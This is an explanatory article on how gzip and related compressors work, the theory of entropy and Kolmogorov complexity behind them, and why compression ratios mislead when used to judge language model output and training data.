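# Compression-based checks on language model text and data, and where they mislead

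## How compressors work and why they are run on model text

Lossless compression, which zip programs use, rewrites a file in fewer bits so that a matching program can restore the original exactly. A file that repeats itself, or uses a few characters far more often than the rest, takes up more bits than it needs, and a compressor removes part of the excess. The size of the compressed file is therefore a rough measure of how regular the original was. This measurement is easy to make because gzip, the best-known compression program, needs no training and works on any string of bytes.

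Researchers measure how much text compresses for several purposes, including spotting broken language model output and looking for text that a model has memorized. They usually want to learn something about a text's quality or origin, but the measurement only shows how much the compressor shrank the text. That amount also depends on the text's length, format and wording, and on the choice of compressor. Separating these effects from quality or origin requires knowing how the compressor works.

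### A sentence through DEFLATE

Both gzip and the zlib library use DEFLATE, a compression method that Phil Katz designed. Deutsch (1996) set out the format in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*. DEFLATE combines two older techniques. LZ77, which Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel published in 1977, replaces repeated stretches of text with references to an earlier occurrence. Huffman coding then gives short codes to frequent symbols and long codes to rare ones.

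Suppose a compressor is given the text "The dog barked all night. The dog barked all night.", which has 51 characters of one byte each. It moves through the text from left to right, looking up the next three bytes at each position in a table of the three-byte sequences that have already occurred. The table is empty at the start, so the compressor writes out "T" unchanged (a "literal") and moves on by one byte. It does the same for each of the first 26 characters, up to and including the space between the sentences, because none of the three-byte sequences it looks up have occurred before. At the second "The", it finds a match. It then compares the two passages character by character, finds that 25 characters agree, and replaces them with a pair of numbers: a distance of 26 and a length of 25. A decompressor reading this pair goes back 26 bytes and copies 25.

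In a longer text, a sequence may have occurred several times before. The compressor Deutsch describes checks the most recent occurrence first and keeps the longest match it finds. Before using that match, it can also check whether a longer one begins a byte later. DEFLATE allows matches of 3 to 258 bytes and distances of up to 32,768 bytes, the "32 KB window". It treats a passage that recurs after a longer gap as new text, which matters a good deal for some of the uses discussed later.

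Huffman coding then encodes the resulting string of literals and pairs. Feldspar (1997), in *An Explanation of the Deflate Algorithm*, gives the example of a five-letter alphabet in which A has a weight of 16, B and C have 32 each, and D and E have 8 each. The algorithm joins the two rarest letters, D and E, into a branch with a weight of 16, joins that branch to A, and continues until all the letters are in one tree. Each letter's code is the path to it from the root, with a 0 or a 1 at each fork, so rare letters, which sit deeper in the tree, get longer codes. In one version of the finished tree, A, B and C take two bits each and D and E take three. If the weights are simple counts, the 96 letters take 208 bits, compared with 288 for a code that uses three bits for every letter.

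DEFLATE uses one such code for both literals and match lengths, and another for distances. The compressor can build codes that suit the text and store them with it, or it can use a fixed set from the specification, which takes up no space. The fixed set is the better choice for a text as short as the dog sentence. With this set, every ordinary English character still takes 8 bits, so the whole saving comes from the match, which takes 17 bits (9 for the length, 8 for the distance) instead of the 200 needed for 25 literals. The table shows the number of bits for the sentence written once, twice and ten times, with single spaces between copies.

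| | One copy | Two copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 25 bytes | 51 bytes | 259 bytes |
| Block header | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Literals | 200 bits | 208 bits | 208 bits |
| Match | none | 17 bits | 21 bits |
| End marker | 7 bits | 7 bits | 7 bits |
| Compressed size | 27 bytes | 30 bytes | 30 bytes |
| Original ÷ compressed | 0.93 | 1.7 | 8.6 |

Ten copies of the dog sentence take no more room than two, because a match may be longer than its distance. In Feldspar's example, "Blah blah blah blah blah!", the decompressor copies characters that the same copying operation has just produced. Nine further dog sentences therefore fit into a single pair with a distance of 26 and a length of 233. An actual program's figures may differ by a byte or so, since the specification leaves the search to the programmer. The file that gzip writes is somewhat larger than the DEFLATE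 data, because the format in Deutsch's *GZIP File Format Specification* (1996) wraps that data together with a check value for detecting corruption.

The single sentence grew from 25 bytes to 27. Some files must grow under any lossless method. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a program that shortened all of them would have to give two files the same compressed form and could not restore both. DEFLATE limits the growth by storing incompressible data as it is, which adds 5 bytes per 32 KB block. Deutsch reports that English text usually compresses by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

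### The compression ratio and its two directions

That factor is the compression ratio, the original size divided by the compressed size. A higher ratio means more repetitive text. Some sources divide the other way, and their ratios are converted here to match.

Sources differ on whether the compression ratio is compressed size over original size or the reverse. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) divides compressed size by original size, so lower values in its charts mean more regular text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) calls the same fraction the "compression rate" and gives it as a percentage. Its figure of 32.3 percent for gzip on a billion bytes of English Wikipedia equals a ratio of 3.1 when original size is divided by compressed size. The word "rate" doesn't reliably indicate which definition is meant. *Robust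 Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's transcription model Whisper, sets a threshold for a "gzip compression rate higher than 2.4", which can only mean original over compressed. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) uses both definitions, describing the ratio in prose as compressed over original but dividing original by compressed size in its formula. The safest way to tell which definition a source uses is to find a plainly repetitive text and check whether its value is higher or lower than those of other texts.

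### Entropy, code length and perplexity

DEFLATE is one of many practical compression methods. The theory of how far any method can compress a message begins with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), in which Shannon studied the savings that a message's statistical structure makes possible. The basic quantity in this theory is entropy, which *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) explains, for a language, as the average number of binary digits per letter when text is translated into zeros and ones as efficiently as possible. English can be compressed considerably because predictable letters need few bits. E is frequent, H tends to follow T, and U almost always follows Q.

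Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, give the definitions in their usual form. A symbol with probability p has an ideal code length of −log₂ p bits, which makes 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Entropy is the average of these code lengths:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

When symbols are drawn from a known distribution p, no lossless code can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy, H(p). Feldspar's five letters, taken as independent draws, have an entropy of 2.08 bits per letter. The Huffman code above uses slightly more, 2.17, because it gives each letter a whole number of bits. The excess is larger when the code suits some other distribution q. The average length is then the cross-entropy, which is H(p) plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between p and q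 and is zero only if the two agree.

A language model can take the place of the letter counts. At each point in a text it gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each probability corresponds to a code length. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue", "green" or "clear" is likely and "refrigerator" is not. Suppose the text goes on "blue this morning." and a model gives the four tokens, including the full stop, these invented probabilities:

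- "blue" 1/4, so 2 bits
- "this" 1/16, so 4 bits
- "morning" 1/2, so 1 bit
- the full stop 1/2, so 1 bit

The continuation has a code length of 8 bits, the same number used to store one character of plain text. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/256, and −log₂(1/256) is also 8.

Perplexity expresses the same information per token. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) defines it as the exponential of the average loss. The loss on a token is its code length, measured in bits or, in most software, in natural-logarithm units. Here the average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. If "refrigerator", with a probability of 1/4096, replaces "blue" and the other probabilities stay the same, the total code length rises to 18 bits and the perplexity to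 about 23.

These code lengths are achievable in practice. Arithmetic coding, which Delétang and colleagues describe in detail, represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1. It starts with the full interval and gives each possible first token a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that actually occurs, then divides that share in the same way for the next token, repeating until the text ends. After "blue this morning." the remaining interval has a width of 1/256, and specifying a number inside it takes 8 bits plus at most one or two more. The receiver needs the same model to retrace the divisions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) concludes that compression with arithmetic coding depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts. Training a language model to lower its loss is the same as training it to compress its training text, even if no one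 runs the coder.

The conversion also works backwards. If a compressor encodes a text in L bits, this can be read as a probability of 2 to the power −L. DEFLATE thus gives the second dog sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁷ after seeing the first, and gives 25 characters without a match a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. It starts with no information about English or anything else, and predicts only from the strings and character frequencies in the file. A language model also uses what it learned in training. It can encode "blue" after "so beautifully" in few bits even though the word has not occurred before, while gzip needs as many bits as for any other four unfamiliar letters of similar frequency. A gzip size therefore mainly measures literal repetition within a text, while perplexity measures predictability given everything the model has learned. Both are upper estimates of an uncomputable ideal, the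 Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text.

### Jobs for a compressed size

The most direct use is catching repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same words or passage until something stops it. The ten dog sentences are a small loop, detectable from their ratio of 8.6. Whisper's decoding procedure includes such a check. When the transcript of a stretch of audio has a ratio above 2.4, the software transcribes the audio again at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. This threshold is below the ratio Deutsch gives as usual for English, and it can work only because Whisper handles thirty seconds of speech at a time and short texts compress badly.

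Compressors are also used to measure sameness across many outputs. A model may write a thousand summaries that all open with the same phrase, even though no single summary is repetitive. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* joins the outputs into one long text before compressing it, so that the compressor can match a stock phrase in one summary to the same phrase in another. A high compression ratio then indicates that the collection lacks variety.

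Developers also filter training data by how well it compresses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a language model of that name, describes removing the most compressible 20 percent and the least compressible 20 percent of a pool of long scientific documents. Removing both groups implies that a good document has a moderate amount of repetition.

Compressed size has a different role in the search for memorized text. A model tends to have low perplexity on passages from its training data, but commonplace or repetitive passages also score low, whether or not the model has seen them. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) therefore divides GPT-2's perplexity on a text by the number of bits the text takes up after zlib compression. A low ratio means the model predicts the text better than its zlib size would suggest. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) explains that zlib, unlike the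 model, was not fitted to the training data. The same ratio can be used to look for contamination, meaning benchmark questions or answers that have leaked into a model's training set.

All of these uses treat repetition or predictability as a proxy for something else, such as a malfunction, dull writing, a worthless document or the model having seen the text before. The proxy can fail in either direction. A correct transcript of a song with a long chorus looks like a loop, and a hundred essays that make the same argument in different words look varied. The zlib score relies on a less obvious assumption. Dividing by the compressed size corrects for easy texts only to the extent that zlib compresses well the same texts that a model predicts well without having seen them. A plain, predictable English sentence with no repeated strings is easy for such a model to predict, but zlib compresses it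 poorly.

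## What algorithmic information theory guarantees

Every practical compressor misses some kinds of regularity, which limits what a compressed size can prove about a text. Much of what we know about those limits comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin began independently in the 1960s.

### The shortest program for a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row. A one-line loop prints them, and a longer row only needs a larger number in the loop, so K grows with the logarithm of the length. The complexity of the digits of π grows just as slowly, even though they look patternless, because one fixed program can print any number of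 them. A string of coin flips almost never has a description much shorter than itself, so the shortest program usually has to contain the string.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If x is a long essay and y is the same essay in capital letters, K(x) is large and K(x|y) is small.

The invariance theorem limits how much these definitions depend on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the two complexities of a string x differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This holds because putting a Java compiler written in Lisp in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a Lisp program for x, so the Lisp complexity is at most the Java complexity plus the length of the compiler. A Lisp compiler written in Java gives the bound in the other direction.

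The length of a compiler hardly matters for a very long string, but for a short one it can outweigh everything else. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that the theorem doesn't specify how long a string must be before the constant stops mattering. A 2,000-character chatbot answer takes up 16,000 bits, and most compilers are far bigger, so it makes little sense to ask for "the" complexity of such an answer. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory inherently asymptotic, meaning that it describes how complexity grows as strings get longer.

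### Why no program can compute K

We can't, in general, find K(x) by running every program up to the length of x and checking which ones print x, because some programs never halt and no general procedure can identify them.

No cleverer method can compute K either. If a program could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. If the second program, including the first, were 100,000 bits long, it would be a 100,000-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if the first program is longer, because we can raise the million-bit threshold to a larger number m, and writing m into a program takes only about 2 log₂ m bits. Grünwald and Vitányi compare this to a paradox about "the least natural number that cannot be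 described in less than twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in thirteen words.

A program can still approach K(x) from above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a procedure that runs every program up to roughly the length of x for a limited number of steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed x, then raises the limit and repeats. The recorded length eventually falls to K(x), but in general no one can tell when it has, since a shorter program may still be running.

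No matching procedure approximates K from below. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) gives a brief proof that any computable lower bound on K stays below some fixed number for all strings, however complex. Mathematical proof has a similar limit. Suppose a set of axioms takes f bits to write down and allows a proof that a particular string, much longer than f bits, is nearly incompressible. A program could search through all proofs until it found this one and then print the string. The string would then have a description of little more than f bits, contradicting the proof. Sound axioms therefore cannot prove that an individual string is random if it is longer than a certain length.

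### Most strings hardly compress

Most strings are nevertheless random. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than n − k bits. Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one string in 1,024 can therefore shrink by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in 10²⁴ by more than 80 bits (ten bytes).

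The counting argument holds for any lossless code chosen in advance, so it applies to gzip as well as to shortest programs. If gzip shortens a file by ten bytes, a fair coin almost certainly did not produce the file's bits. This is a weak conclusion for text, because hardly anyone would think an essay was random. Ordinary English shrinks by more than half, whether it is well or badly written. Kolmogorov complexity is also highest for pure noise, so theorists have proposed separate measures of meaningful structure, such as sophistication and logical depth.

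### A ceiling without a floor

A compressed file is already most of a program. Let C(x) be the compressed version of x, and |C(x)| its length in bits. A decompressor followed by C(x) prints x, and the shortest program for x cannot be longer than this combination:

K(x) ≤ |C(x)| + c

Here c is the length of the decompressor plus a few bits for joining the two parts, and it is the same for every x. The inequality holds for every lossless compressor, including gzip and a language model with an arithmetic coder. For the language model, c includes all of the model's weights.

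The inequality bounds K(x) only from above. If |C(x)| is far below the length of x, the compressed file is evidence that x is regular. If |C(x)| is close to the length of x, K(x) may be large or tiny. For example, gzip does not shrink the binary digits of π, yet a short program prints them. Zenil and colleagues state the general rule that successful compression is enough to show that a string is not random, but failure to compress does not show that it is random. Comparisons between texts have the same weakness. If gzip makes one text smaller than another of equal length, the second may still have the lower complexity, because both compressed sizes are only upper bounds.

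For short texts, the constant c makes even the upper bound on K uninformative. Gunzip, the program that restores gzip files, took up 53,716 bytes on one desktop computer in 2003. With that program, the inequality gives a 2,000-character answer an upper bound of more than 53,716 bytes, although a program that quotes the answer in full needs little more than 2,000. The counting argument has no such constant, because it only limits how many strings a given code can shorten. A small gzip file therefore still shows that a short answer is unlike coin flips, even though it barely constrains the answer's K.

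### What Lempel and Ziv's theorems promise

A separate guarantee covers LZ77, the matching method inside gzip, and its relatives. These compressors are universal, meaning that without prior knowledge of a source, they eventually compress its output to its entropy rate, the average number of bits of new information per character. Stanford's lecture notes, *Lempel-Ziv Compression*, explain this through match length. After n characters, pointing to an earlier position takes about log₂ n bits. If the entropy rate is H, the longest match with earlier text is typically about (log₂ n)/H characters long, so the pointer uses about H bits per character. For a source with an entropy rate of 1 bit per character and a history of 32,768 characters, a pointer takes 15 bits and covers about 15 characters.

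The guarantee requires the source to be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not drift, and ergodic, meaning that a single long output shows all of its typical behaviour. A source that tosses a coin once to choose English or French, then writes only in that language, is not ergodic. The text must also be unlimited in length, as must the window in the sliding-window version that gzip uses. Wyner and Ziv (1994), in *The sliding-window Lempel-Ziv algorithm is asymptotically optimal*, proved that the compression rate approaches the entropy as the window grows to infinity. Seroussi (2021), in *Lossless Data Compression*, writes their theorem as a double limit, with the length of the text going to infinity first and the window afterwards.

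These results do not establish how long a text has to be. Wu (2026), in *Lempel–Ziv Parsing with Match-Length-Dependent Windows*, notes that no rate of convergence holds for all stationary ergodic sources. According to *Quantifying hidden order out of equilibrium* (2017), the excess over the entropy generally shrinks like 1 divided by the logarithm of the length. At that rate, halving the excess left after a thousand characters takes a million characters. *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series* (2008) compared four Lempel-Ziv estimators with several other kinds and found that bias was the main source of error in all of them. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, so averaging over many short texts does not remove it, and they cannot replace a long text.

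A single reply from a language model breaks the length condition, since it ends after hundreds or thousands of characters. It often breaks stationarity too, because an answer may move from prose to a list to computer code, and a reply that falls into a repetition loop changes its statistics abruptly. Ergodicity can't be relied on either, because one reply shows how the model responds to one prompt but reveals little about the rest of its behaviour. The 32 KB window matters least, since most replies fit within it, though a thousand replies joined into one file do not.

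Hadad and colleagues justify scoring single documents with gzip by noting that universal coding adapts to recurring patterns. Their scores reliably measure repetition in those documents, but the theorem doesn't show that they estimate the entropy of the human or model that wrote the text.

Another theorem needs no assumptions about a source. For any infinite sequence, Lempel and Ziv's LZ78 compresses as well in the limit as any encoder with a finite number of internal states, even one built for that sequence. *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules* (2025) describes the resulting measure as the counterpart of the entropy rate for individual sequences. But the guarantee still holds only at infinite length, and the comparison leaves out more powerful programs, such as the one that prints π.

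### Shalizi's test

Physicists had begun to use gzip to estimate both Kolmogorov complexity and entropy rates when the statistician Cosma Shalizi tried it on data with a known answer. Shalizi's *Complexity, Entropy and the Physics of gzip* (2003) describes a small pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose output resembles coin flips. It printed a string of 0s and 1s of a chosen length. The compiled program, including its seed (the fixed starting value), took up 15,574 bytes, so the complexity of its output is at most 15,574 bytes plus the few needed to state the length. For comparison, Shalizi compressed the output with gzip and added the size of gunzip, 53,716 bytes, to the result, as the inequality above requires.

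| Characters printed | gzip file plus gunzip | Generator plus length | gzip file per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53,959 bytes | 15,576 bytes | 0.243 bytes |
| 10,000 | 55,409 bytes | 15,576 bytes | 0.169 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 212,641 bytes | 15,577 bytes | 0.159 bytes |
| 100,000,000 | 15,949,691 bytes | 15,578 bytes | 0.159 bytes |

For a hundred million characters, the estimate from gzip is about a thousand times the size of the generator. It is still a valid upper bound on K, but it is far too high to be a useful estimate.

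The last column gives the estimate of the entropy rate. The true rate is 0 because the generator is periodic. Even if the characters were coin flips, the rate would be 1 bit, or 0.125 bytes, per character. The gzip estimate stays 27 percent above this coin-flip rate from a million characters to a hundred million. Shalizi also measured how much the compressed file grew when the output was 1,000 characters longer, which gave about the same estimate.

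CSSR, a program Shalizi helped write for fitting statistical models to sequences, came within 0.00001 of the apparent rate of 0.125 after only a thousand characters. Like gzip, it missed the true rate of 0, because neither program could detect the generator behind the digits. Unlike CSSR, gzip also measured the apparent randomness inaccurately.

In a note dated 2 December 2003, Shalizi passed on an explanation from a reader, Matthew Berryman. The Lempel-Ziv theorem requires matches of unlimited length, whereas gzip caps them at 258 bytes, and Shalizi suspected that the cap kept the estimate at 0.159. The cap can hardly be the cause here. In data that resembles coin flips, a given run of 20 characters has only about a 3 percent chance of having occurred in the previous 32,768 characters, which is as far back as gzip searches, so matches end long before they reach 258. This small window is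 a more likely cause, along with the shortcuts gzip takes in searching it. Wu mentions that practical encoders check only a limited number of earlier positions.

The same figures give a compression ratio of 6.3, more than twice the usual value for English. The ratio is high because the file uses eight bits for each character, although there are only two possible characters. Anyone who read the ratio as a measure of repetition would mistake these patternless digits for very repetitive text.

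### From complexity to distance

The information distance between two strings x and y measures how unlike they are. It is the larger of the conditional complexities K(x|y) and K(y|x). Apart from a small logarithmic term, this is the length of the shortest program that turns either string into the other. *Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) uses pictures as examples. A photograph and its negative are close because "invert every pixel" converts each into the other. Turning a blank canvas into the *Mona Lisa* takes a full description of the painting, but the reverse takes almost none. The two are still far apart because the distance uses the larger value.

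A difference of 1,000 bits is trivial between strings of a million bits and total between strings of 1,000 bits. The normalized information distance (NID) therefore divides the information distance, D(x, y), by the larger of the two complexities:

NID(x, y) = D(x, y) / max{K(x), K(y)}

The normalized information distance runs from about 0 for strings with the same information to about 1 for strings that share none. Its appeal is its universality. The unnormalized information distance exceeds any other reasonable distance by at most a constant. A distance is reasonable here if a program can approximate it from above and it does not place too many strings close to any one string. Vitányi (2012), in *Information Distance*, makes the corresponding claim for the normalized version, that if two objects are close by any computable standard of similarity, they are also close by this one. In principle,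 it would detect a shared author, topic or rhyme scheme without anyone specifying which to look for.

Since no program can compute K, none can use this formula directly. The normalized compression distance (NCD) substitutes Z, the size of a string under a real compressor. A program like gzip has no way to read y for free, but K(x|y) is approximately K(xy) − K(y), where xy is the two strings joined together. Substituting this gives

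NCD(x, y) = (Z(xy) − min{Z(x), Z(y)}) / max{Z(x), Z(y)}

With DEFLATE's fixed codes, "The dog barked all night." compresses to 27 bytes, and two copies joined without a space compress to 29 bytes, so the sentence's NCD from itself is (29 − 27)/27, or 0.07. "A hound yelps until dawn." also compresses to 27 bytes. The two sentences have no three-character sequence in common, so they take 52 bytes when joined the same way, and their NCD is (52 − 27)/27, or 0.93. They mean much the same, but their NCD is almost as high as it can be for two sentences.

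The formula behaves like a distance only if the compressor meets certain conditions. One is that adding a second copy of a text should barely increase the compressed size. gzip fails this condition once the text is longer than its window.

A better compressor would bring NCD closer to NID on many files, but Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009), in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*, proved that no procedure can converge to NID from above or from below with reasonable precision. The distance of a string from itself is roughly 1/K(x), so upper bounds that converged to this distance would give lower bounds that converged to K(x), which no program can produce. Convergence from below fails because two strings can be connected by a very short, very slow program even when no program that runs for a limited time can detect a relation between them.

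Bauwens and Blinnikov strengthened the result by proving that, for any margin of error smaller than 1/2, no procedure that approaches its answer from one side stays within that margin for all pairs of strings. So with any compressor, NCD differs from the ideal distance by almost 1/2 or more on some pairs, while always answering 1/2 achieves a margin of 1/2. NCD also lacks the one-sided guarantee of compressed size, because its numerator subtracts one upper bound from another and the result may be too high or too low.

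### Do compressors estimate K at all?

These are worst cases, and the pairs that cause them may be rare among real files. Vitányi defends compressors on these grounds, assuming that natural data contain no hidden mathematical constructions like π and that their regularities are mainly the kind a good compressor finds. If so, K would not be much smaller than the compressed size. Vitányi accepts that nobody can check this for a given file, because the gap between its compressed size and K is always unknown.

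The evidence for NCD comes from practical tests. Vitányi and colleagues used it to build an evolutionary tree from the mitochondrial DNA of 20 mammals, and every branch agreed with the accepted classification. They also used gzip on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to sort 16 languages into European, African and American groups, with only a few misplaced. They cite a test by Keogh and colleagues that compared a closely related measure with 51 methods from data-mining conferences. The related measure did best at grouping data of mixed kinds and at detecting anomalies.

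In a rebuttal, *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, Zenil (2020) argues that Lempel-Ziv compressors count repetitions and thereby track Shannon entropy, and that their successes have little to do with algorithmic complexity. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on follows an obvious rule, but a method that looks for repeated strings cannot discover it. On this view, the assumption about natural data takes for granted what it needs to show.

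Zenil's alternative is to run trillions of very small programs and tabulate how often each short string is produced, on the principle that strings with short programs are produced often. The method cuts longer strings into pieces and combines the pieces' scores. Vitányi objects that the theorem behind this principle has an unknown constant, probably well above 100 bits, whereas the complexities being estimated are below about 20 bits. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) treats both approaches as usable in practice, but warns that the table-based one depends on the choice of table and can have sizable constants for short strings. Neither side has a method that reliably measures the K of a paragraph.

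*Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) suggests that ordinary compressors should give reasonable estimates when the data comes from a process with little computing power, such as a machine with a fixed number of states. They should fail when the process has a lot of computing power, or when it produces pseudo-random patterns like those in Shalizi's test.

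The language tree fits Zenil's account better than Vitányi's. It placed English among the Romance languages, although English is Germanic by descent. Vitányi and colleagues attributed this to the many English words that come from French and Latin, which means gzip had matched shared vocabulary. The tree was a useful map of the languages, but repeated strings are enough to explain it.

Language model text is a particularly awkward case for anyone who wants K itself. When a model chooses its tokens at random, the software normally uses a pseudo-random number generator, as Shalizi did, so someone with the same model, software and hardware can reproduce the output from the prompt and the seed. Given the model, software and hardware, a million words of output may therefore have a conditional complexity of a few hundred bytes. A compressor without the seed can't realistically find this description.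 Finding it wouldn't help anyone looking for repetition loops or stock phrases either, because it would be just as short for a varied collection of stories as for the same story told a thousand times. People running those checks want to know how much the text repeats itself, and gzip is useful to them because it counts repetitions, which is what Zenil criticizes it for.

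## Why compressibility is not meaning

How well a text compresses doesn't show whether it is useful. A railway timetable repeats station names and a model stuck in a loop repeats the same sentence, so both compress well, but only the timetable is useful. A doctor's shorthand compresses badly, as does a string of random characters, even though the shorthand is useful.

| | Useful | Useless |
|---|---|---|
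| Compresses well | A timetable, a statute, a song with a refrain | One sentence printed a hundred times |
| Compresses badly | Shorthand notes, a list of precise measurements | Random characters |

gzip encodes the second chorus of a song just as it encodes the second pass of a loop, as a match that takes a few bytes. In a statute the repetition is deliberate. If section 4 of a licensing act mentions "the licence holder" and section 5 "the permit owner", a court may decide that these are different people, so careful drafters keep to one phrase.

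Shorthand can carry a lot of meaning with little repetition for a compressor to use. Suppose a cardiologist receives the note "64M, CP x2h, ECG ST elev inf leads, ASA 300 given, to cath lab 14:20". It describes a 64-year-old man with two hours of chest pain and signs of a heart attack, who has had aspirin and is due in the catheterization laboratory at 14:20. No sequence of three characters occurs twice in the note, so DEFLATE finds no match.

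Measurements are harder to classify by compression ratio. If the digits in a list of readings are unpredictable, each digit carries 3.3 bits of information but takes up 8 bits, so no lossless method can average a ratio above 2.4. A list of random digits has the same limit, which is only a little below the usual ratio for English. For characters drawn uniformly at random from the 95 printable ones on a keyboard, the limit is 1.2.

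A substitution cipher shows how little a text's meaning affects its compressed size. The cipher replaces every "a" in an essay with "q", every "b" with "m" and so on, with a different replacement for each letter. Nobody can read the result without the key, but repeated strings still repeat, and each new letter appears as often as the one it replaced. When DEFLATE builds its codes to suit the text, the compressed size hardly changes.

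A compression ratio therefore doesn't establish a document's quality, whether it is high, low or moderate. Ordinary prose tends to have a moderate ratio, so a rule that keeps only documents with moderate ratios, like the one Olmo 3 applied to scientific documents, relies on good documents resembling typical prose. Such a rule can discard the timetable and the shorthand along with the loop and the random characters, and it keeps the ciphered essay. It may still improve a collection in which loops and garbage outnumber tables and notes, but someone has to read a sample to find out whether they do.

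### Text that models can use and people can't

Usefulness also depends on the reader. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked language models to rewrite documents in as few tokens as possible for another model to read. The instructions were to keep every detail but ignore human readability, mixing languages and replacing phrases with symbols or emoji. The researchers call the result BabelTele. In one compressed court judgment, "Δ1 lend qual=>Joint liab" means that the first defendant lent out its business qualification and therefore shares the liability.

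The first experiment used ten long passages from QuALITY, a reading test with four-option questions, and asked three questions about each. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an ordinary summary and a BabelTele version of every passage. For Llama-3-8B, average perplexity was 9.6 on the originals, 11.3 on the summaries and 176.6 on BabelTele. Across the eight models tested, BabelTele had 14 to 22 times the perplexity of the originals. University students answered fewer questions correctly from BabelTele than from the original text, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high.

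In the paper's main result, a model kept 99.5 percent of its accuracy with the text cut to 27.9 percent of its original length. How much accuracy a model keeps depends on which model rewrites the text. On 214 QuALITY questions, six models all kept at least 95 percent of their full-text accuracy when they read GPT-5.4's versions, but only 74 to 81 percent when they read Kimi's. Guessing gets a quarter of these questions right, so Kimi's versions lost more information than those percentages suggest.

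Compact text can also take more work to read. DeepSeek produced about five times as many reasoning tokens to answer from Kimi's versions as from the originals. Complete sentences and connecting words are redundant in Shannon's sense, but they help readers follow a text, and the students did worse without them.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments with BabelTele show that a text can have a very long code under a language model and still contain most of what a reader needs. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text would reject BabelTele along with random characters. The experiments measured perplexity, not gzip size, so they don't show BabelTele's compression ratio.

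### Two-part descriptions and sophistication

Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), doesn't measure content either. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) points out that K(x) counts both the bits that describe a string's structure and those that describe its randomness. The measures below separate the two. Like K, they are low for a constant string, but they are also low for a random string, for which K is high.

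Kolmogorov made an early proposal of this kind at a symposium in Tallinn in the early 1970s, as *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) recounts. His proposal describes a string x in two parts. The first part, the model, specifies a set S of strings that includes x. The second part gives the position of x in S, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of physical observations, where the model contains the law of gravity and the experimental settings, and the second part contains the measurement errors.

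For a smaller example, take a string of 500 pairs of bits, each pair being either 01 or 10 according to a coin flip. Three possible models are:

- **All strings of 1,000 bits.** The model is very short, but the position takes 1,000 bits.
- **All strings of 500 such pairs.** The model takes perhaps a few dozen bits, and the position takes 500.
- **This string alone.** The position takes no bits, but the model takes over 500, because it has to list every coin flip.

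The last two give almost the same total, which is about K(x). The difference is that the single-string model includes the noise. The structure of the string is therefore the smallest model that brings the total down to about K(x), and the length of that model is the string's sophistication, a measure that Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version of the definition:

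nsoph_c(x) = min over S of { K(S) : K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c }

The condition requires x to be a typical member of S, meaning that, given S, no description of x is more than c bits shorter than one that states its position in the set.

The Kolmogorov structure function shows this trade-off by giving the length of the shortest two-part description for each limit α on model length. In the example, it starts near 1,000 bits, falls to about 500 once α is large enough for the rule about pairs, and stays there. According to *Meaningful Information*, the sophistication is the value of α at which the function reaches K(x). For a string of a thousand zeros, this value is very small because "all zeros" is a very short model. The function starts at K(x) for a random string, because no model improves on the set of all strings of its length.

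gzip doesn't make this separation. When DEFLATE builds codes to suit a text, it does store a small model, the table of code lengths, but that table only reflects how often characters, match lengths and distances occur. The rest of the compressed file mixes structure with noise. A match may stand for a legal term that the drafter had to repeat or for a loop, and the total size includes both.

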